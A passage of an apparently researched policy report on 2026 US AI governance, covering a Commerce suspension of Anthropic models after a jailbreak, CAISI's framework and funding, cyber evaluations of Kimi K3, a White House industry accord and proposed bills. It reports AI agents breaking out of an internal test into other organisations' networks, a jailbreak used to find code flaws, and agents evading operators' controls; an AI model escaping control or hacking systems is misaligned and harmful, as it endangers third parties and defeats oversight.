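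Lutnick used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Under that law, Commerce can privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department had done this fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking machines to China. It had never used such a letter so broadly, and the models had not previously been subject to export controls.

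Commerce did not publish the letter or its reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak in which a user asked Fable 5 to read a particular program's code and fix its flaws. The company said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known, and that other models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

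Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small, and outsiders could not examine the evidence. Its argument about defenders is still good, because finding flaws to repair them requires much the same skill as finding them to exploit. Any model useful for security work would fail a test that counts every success at this task as a dangerous jailbreak.

Anthropic also said the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Transformer reported that CAISI seemed to have tested the model days before it went offline and that its director, Chris Fall, had received a briefing on the model's abilities. But CAISI was only "peripherally involved" in the decision. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, while Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to restore access and other officials argued over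 the terms. Transformer's account relies partly on unnamed sources, but its broad point is plausible because CAISI had no authority to make or overrule the decision.

On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a defined set of trusted partners. On 30 June, after 18 days of export controls, Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5 (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The public record does not show what, if anything, Anthropic had to do in return.

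Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration. No known order required this, so it was formally OpenAI's decision. But Commerce had just shown that it could take a competitor's models off the market without notice, so it is hard to call OpenAI's cooperation purely voluntary.

The suspension troubled both supporters and opponents of stronger oversight. Anthropic itself said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Five senators made a similar argument on 3 August in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked which standards and legal powers the administration was using, how it distinguished an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and how a company could challenge a decision. They also asked whether officials had demanded changes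 to models under threat of export controls.

The senators warned that sudden suspensions would drive customers to Chinese models. They cited one Chinese laboratory's share price, which had roughly doubled after the suspension. That rise reflects investors' hopes and is weak evidence that customers switched. The senators' point about predictability is stronger, because a hospital or bank cannot sensibly build an essential service on a model that could suddenly become unavailable.

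### The framework officials would not publish

The 60-day deadline for the testing framework was 1 August. On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to The Next Web. Only the benchmark and threshold were classified, but the official said the framework's unclassified status did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

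OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. On 4 August they joined Meta, Nvidia and others at a White House meeting about the finished version. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. The White House would not say when companies would start using the framework, so it is not known whether any model went through the new process by the end of August.

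Outsiders know the framework's contents only from press accounts based on unnamed sources. The framework reportedly covers models that are closed (the developer does not release the weights), have state-of-the-art abilities and present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that it did not clearly define the last two conditions. Officials from several agencies would review the model together and keep it in a high-security environment with detailed logs. The developer would limit its own employees' access during the 30 days.

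Companies would reportedly submit models as close to launch as possible. That timing helps officials test what customers will use but does little about dangers that arise earlier. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models, including an unreleased one, had broken out of an internal test and into another company's network. A review shortly before launch would have come too late to prevent this.

The apparent exclusion of open-weight models is a more serious gap. A developer can correct or withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open models. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones and would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA, but American developers might. Some smaller laboratories that work with open weights disliked the exclusion because they feared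 customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had welcomed CAISI's creation, said a rulebook "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had opposed Biden's order, accused the administration of secretly building a "de facto licensing regime" that could be more burdensome than that order. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency to do the testing in the open.

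The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since attackers could learn from published questions. That reason does not apply to the definition of a covered model, the steps of the review or a way to appeal, all of which the government could publish without revealing any test questions. Thierer's comparison with Biden was too harsh on the text of the June order, which imposed no duties on developers, though the suspension of Fable 5 partly supported it.

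By early August the White House had also launched Gold Eagle, a programme that finds software vulnerabilities and coordinates AI-powered cyber defence. Trump had given a similar job to the Treasury's clearinghouse, which was due on 2 July.

### CAISI's leaders, staff and money

CAISI lost two directors in the months when demand for its work grew fastest. Collin Burns, an AI researcher who had worked at Anthropic, held the job for four days in April. The Washington Post reported that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over later that month and resigned in July. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then also became acting head of CAISI.

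It is not clear why Fall left. A congressional letter in August repeated a claim that the White House had ousted both men, but other reports said Fall had resigned. The Burns case did more obvious damage, because the companies that build frontier models employ many of the people who know how to test them, and a researcher who leaves one of these companies for the government now has to wonder whether having worked there will count against them.

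CAISI's budget hardly changed while its work grew. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put this at about one-eighth of the British institute's annual budget. Transformer gave a lower ratio, almost six to one, because it counted a loan from a federal technology fund that brought CAISI's money for the year to about $15 million. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

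CAISI had about 30 employees, roughly the same as at the start of 2025, while the British institute had more than three times as many. Transformer also compared the documents that companies publish with their models. Those for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This may understate CAISI's work, since companies choose what to include and some of its findings could be classified. Still, it is a poor result for the US government, since both companies are American.

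The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, called the centre "chronically underfunded" and recommended $50 million to $100 million a year, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The Federation of American Scientists had proposed up to $155 million a year, plus at least as much again to set up secure computing facilities and other infrastructure. OpenAI also asked policymakers to strengthen the centre.

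In July Kratsios told the House science committee that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" and that private companies could easily outbid the government for the experts it needed. Six months earlier he had wanted the centre to concentrate on standards. The committee had already voted unanimously for H.R. 9363, a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thought CAISI would need closer to $100 million, but withdrew an amendment for that amount. Transformer reported that a House budget rule had limited the committee to $20 million.

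### The halt in published evaluations

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies carried out Trump's order. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who had gained influence under the order. CAISI would continue to test models and share the results within the government.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made the first known objection from Congress. In a letter published on 26 June, he asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's new role but argued that public findings help outside researchers improve their tests and help businesses avoid insecure Chinese models. He cited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek, the latest of which appeared on 1 May.

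The halt was not complete. On 23 July, a week after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, NIST published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI gave the model 41 recent flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser and asked it to develop attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The most capable models they compared it with did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

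The institutes also tested the model on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models, but completed the attack in one of its ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a path for the attack, so the result suggests a danger to small, poorly protected networks more than to well-defended ones.

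Users got this useful information four days before Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, but it covered only hacking. In its December 2025 evaluation of an earlier Kimi model, CAISI had also tested how often the model repeated Chinese Communist Party talking points. On 13 August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick why CAISI had stopped publishing such results, which the AI Action Plan had directed it to produce. Khanna (2026) also asked why Commerce had removed the page about the testing agreements and who would manage the risks of Chinese models while CAISI lacked a permanent director.

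The omission may have an innocent explanation, because the institutes called the July assessment preliminary and could run only some of their tests on the version of Kimi K3 available to them. That does not explain the wider halt in publishing, which the Associated Press was still describing in November. It makes sense to keep a newly found flaw secret until the developer has fixed it, but the scores and general findings CAISI had been publishing gave attackers little help. Without those results, customers have to rely on what developers report about their own models, on private evaluators whose access the companies control, and on the British government.

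## The White House accord, the second renaming and the new Congress, September to December 2026

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents running on their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Supporters of federal rules, who had mostly argued from hypothetical risks, could now cite real incidents. Even some industry leaders asked Washington for regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, but Trump ruled it out and asked the companies to police themselves.

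### The accord of 29 September

Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House on 29 September. As the meeting ended, he and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

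The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four undertakings. Each company agreed to:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as their developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways
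2. have an internal team check that these controls are working and that someone fixes any problems
3. work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended
4. put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the work and receiving the reports

The last three undertakings are only as effective as the controls a company chooses under the first. An auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended could pass a company whose controls were designed to do very little. Illinois's compliance audit has the same weakness. The undertakings also set no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or delay its release.

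The accord has no legal force, though its signatories wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

More than a month later, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could both report success after very different audits. Each company also decides how much its outside evaluators can see and whether to keep using them. The four undertakings do not require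 a company to publish an auditor's findings or send them to the government.

The promises could still have legal consequences. The law firm Arnold & Porter warned in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a signatory that broke its promises could face claims of deceptive business practices. A publicly traded signatory could also face action from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for misleading investors. Customers might write the four undertakings into their contracts, and courts might come to treat them as the normal standard of care, even for companies that did not sign.

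This is probably the accord's best chance of having some force, but a claim that a company hired no auditor or set up no board committee would be much easier to prove than a claim that its controls were not "robust", the word the accord uses.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) points out that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since competitors would be agreeing on how to run their businesses. Plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

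### The accord and the commitments of July 2023

All of the six companies except xAI had also signed Biden's voluntary commitments. Nvidia signed with the second group in September 2023. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 but not in 2026.

| Subject | Commitments of July 2023 | Accord of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies, and eight more that September | Six companies and the president |
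| Models | For pledges about particular models, only those more powerful than any on the market in summer 2023 | Frontier models, with no stated threshold |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming for major public releases | Monitoring during training and deployment; no separate promise to test before release |
| Dangers | Biological, chemical and radiological risks; hacking; control of physical systems; self-copying | Cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; unintended hacking or access by the company's own models |
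| Role of outsiders | Attack the model to find flaws | Assess whether the company's controls work |
| Internal oversight | No specific structure | A dedicated team and an independent board committee |
| Information for governments | Companies share what they learn about dangerous capabilities | No such undertaking |
| Information for the public | Reports on new models, including safety evaluations | No such undertaking |
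| Cooperation between companies | Sharing information about risks | Regular meetings to set standards and best practices |
| Model weights | Restricted access to unreleased weights | No specific undertaking |
| Flaws found by outsiders | Rewards for reporting them | No such undertaking |
| Labelling, research on social harms, socially useful AI | One pledge on each | No such undertakings |
| Duration | Until regulations on substantially the same issues take effect | No end date; companies commit whether or not a law requires the steps |

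The accord is better suited to the problem that had alarmed people that summer than the 2023 commitments, which concentrated on public releases. An agent can escape before release, during training or an internal test. The 2026 signatories promised to monitor models at those stages and to prevent unintended hacking. They also gave their boards a specific job, so directors will find it harder to claim they weren't told about a failure.

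In most other respects, the companies promised more in the 2023 text. Those commitments were more specific and included giving governments and the public information they could use to check on the companies. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish much of the same information, so the public loses less from its omission from the accord than it would have in 2023. For the large developers that signed it, the accord's main additions to their existing state duties are the board committee and an outside audit before Illinois begins requiring one in 2028.

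The accord calls for controls at "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", but it is unclear how many other companies this is meant to include. Crowell & Moring noted that very few companies train such models but many deploy them. Read literally, the phrase covers only companies that do both, which would exclude a hospital or bank that buys access to a model.

### Executive Order 14434 and the new name

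On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" across the executive branch. Agencies must use the new terms in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. Trump also wrote that the executive branch would "not acknowledge" the old terms in any applicable setting. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* includes the full text.

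Under section 2(b) of the order, agencies do not have to alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or other historical documents, so OMB's April 2025 memorandum can keep its category of high-impact AI. The National AI Initiative Act keeps its name because the order cannot change a statute. The order also places no duty on private companies.

Trump had already complained to the United Nations on 22 September that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes him as saying a week later, "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial. It's very powerful." Hindustan Times described the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter AI guardrails. The new name had not caught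 on by late October. Crowell & Moring cited another poll in which 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred "super intelligence".

For now, "super intelligence" has the same legal meaning as "artificial intelligence". Section 3 of EO 14434 adopts the definition in the 2020 Act, which Mondaq (2026) summarises as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by humans. That includes a simple program that predicts which tax returns contain errors. Researchers, however, normally use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far more capable than people. A member of Congress who reads that an agency has bought "super intelligence" now has to ask what kind of software it is.

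The order could matter more if Congress changes the federal definition of AI. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of super intelligence that reflected the capabilities of today's most advanced systems. Kratsios also had to assess whether it should modify or replace the existing 2020 definition, which many grant programmes, contract terms and reporting duties rely on, according to Mondaq. A definition limited to frontier models could remove ordinary prediction software from those rules, while a broader one could bring in products that nobody now treats as AI. The legislative package could arguably also include preemption of state laws, according to Mondaq, though the order does not mention it.

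Kratsios had until 28 November to deliver the proposal, and by early December there was no public report that he had. He may have delivered it privately, because the order required him to send it to the president but did not require anyone to publish it. Gulf News reported that the proposal would go to Congress, but Congress would receive it only if Trump or Kratsios sent it.

Trump has since gone beyond his order. According to Arnold & Porter, he posted on 8 October that the White House considered anyone who said "artificial intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the SEC would soon make the new term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the SEC immediately explained how. *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, suggested that SEC staff could issue guidance or question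 companies about the wording of their filings. A binding rule would probably require formal rulemaking and a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech under the First Amendment.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI and handle the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. He named four leaders:

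- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who leads the group and chaired the SEC in Trump's first term
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael, the Defense Department's under secretary for research and engineering, who wrote the memo behind the department's case against Anthropic
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce

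Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* adds that Kupor is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose co-founder Ben Horowitz had attacked Biden's computation thresholds. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. None of them runs the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main civilian testers of AI models.

The White House released little about the group's powers. According to press accounts of its charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Clayton chairs the group and the other three are vice chairs. Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and David Sacks, the former AI adviser, is an outside participant. The group has 120 days to report to Trump, so its report should be ready in early 2027. It is to cover AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models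 and the possible consequences of excessive regulation.

The most important question in the group's reported charter is whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Congress would probably have to create such a duty. If it did, frontier developers would again have to give the government information about themselves, as they did before Trump revoked EO 14110.

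Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue with the industry. He compared the task with finance, where the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out models of risk with the companies they regulate. But those agencies have statutory powers, so a bank that disagrees with the Federal Reserve's examiners still has to deal with them. Nothing released about the Force gives it power over AI companies or a role in enforcing the accord.

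Representative Lori Trahan, co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told CNN that the initiative lacked a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. This fairly describes its legal basis, because a president can dissolve such a group as easily as he announced it. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge presented model safety as a national security matter that called for secrecy, and overshadowed risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Ferguson's FTC does handle consumer protection, but enforcing the law on deceptive practices might require him to investigate companies whose cooperation the Force needs.

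### CAISSI and the White House

The testing body at NIST received its third name in autumn 2026, about sixteen months after its second. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). As with the first renaming, Commerce could make the change without Congress. ExecutiveGov reported that in October CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or evaluation.

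In November CAISSI still had no permanent director, and NIST's head was running it on an acting basis. On 8 November the Associated Press (AP) reported that White House involvement had grown. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The AP did not identify the office, and the White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI.

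Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others argue that closeness to the president could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money.

Both arguments have some basis. CAISSI was never very independent, since the Commerce Secretary can rewrite its mission and administration officials had already told it in June to stop publishing evaluations. But an informal reporting line makes interference harder to trace, because if a finding changes after a phone call from the White House, there may be no written order for Congress to request. Still, a small office with no permanent director needs a powerful supporter. The White House could propose a larger budget, but Congress would have to approve it, and there was no sign of an increase by early December.

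Funding would not settle what CAISSI's purpose is. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing has if the largest companies set up their own evaluations and hire outsiders. One possible answer is that CAISSI can bring in classified expertise and does not depend on a developer for its income. But the companies still decide whether to give it their models.

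It also needs better methods for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, said that older tests check only the final result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight. The agent might have made a serious mistake along the way, and testers would find it only by examining every step, which is slow work for an office of about 30 people.

### The midterm elections and the next Congress

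Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take control on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues counted at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats for the party as of 1 December, including those of independents who side with it.

AI seems to have influenced the vote. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This is weak evidence of demand for frontier safety rules, because the question covered AI and data centres together. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, so many were probably thinking about electricity bills and land.

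Oversight will change first, since committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's agreement. Democrats plan to investigate chip exports, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The investigation of incident disclosure could be particularly useful, because state laws keep individual incident reports confidential. Trump's November instruction that federal contractors coordinate with the White House on congressional requests may slow some of these investigations.

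It is not yet clear who will lead the new Congress's work on AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, did not rule out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs lobbied against one to protect their own authority. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint House-Senate committee. Schumer had not taken a position on one. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess serious AI failures and advise Congress on them.

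Besides the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was rewriting, members had proposed or planned several measures on frontier models and AI agents:

| Proposal | Main supporters | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Senator Mark Warner, Democrat | Create a NIST-led process to test and verify models; ban software meant to bypass safety controls |
| AI incident framework | Senator Maria Cantwell, Democrat | Require prompt reports of serious incidents, including loss of control over agents |
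| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu, Democrat | Require companies to be able to shut down their systems; let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Representative Josh Gottheimer, Democrat | Have NIST write and maintain standards for organisations that use AI agents |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Senators Josh Hawley, Republican, and Chris Murphy, Democrat | Let people sue operators and developers of agents over hacking |
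| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders, independent, and Representative Greg Casar, Democrat | Bar the release of superintelligence; pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Representative Ro Khanna, Democrat | Ban models capable of improving themselves until safeguards exist; impose criminal penalties for some violations |

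Warner's proposal would best protect federal testing from a change of president because it would put a testing process into statute. He may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, won a House seat and wants federal safety requirements with independently verified standards, fines and whistleblower protections.

The Sanders and Casar bill defines superintelligence by criteria that include breaking into secured systems and continuing to operate when a human tries to shut it down. Its definition is much closer to researchers' usage than Trump's is. If Congress adopted both definitions, federal law could ban "superintelligence" while the executive branch called every chatbot it bought "super intelligence".

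Democrats cannot enact any of these bills alone if Trump objects. With 56 senators, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes usually required to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Incident reporting and testing have the best prospects, since some Republicans already support them and the accord's signatories have accepted outside audits in principle. A ban on advanced development has weaker prospects because Trump wants the United States to dominate the technology.

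### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Congress had one more chance to legislate on AI before the handover, through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, which members were still negotiating. Both federal AI statutes, of 2020 and 2022, had become law as parts of larger defence bills. In mid-November the main obstacles to agreement were total defence spending and the prospect of renewed military action against Iran, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

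The main AI proposals known to be under discussion in late November concerned chip exports, not model safety. Members of both parties, including House Speaker Mike Johnson and Jeffries, supported adding chip export controls to the defence bill. One version would permanently end sales of top-end chips to China and stop Chinese customers from using them remotely. No provision on frontier safety or testing was known to have secured a place in a final bill, though a long defence bill can contain smaller AI provisions that attract little notice.

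If the negotiators don't finish before the current Congress ends, the next one will have to start again with a new bill. Adam Smith and Jack Reed, the Democrats in line to chair the House and Senate armed services committees according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), would then have much more say over its contents.
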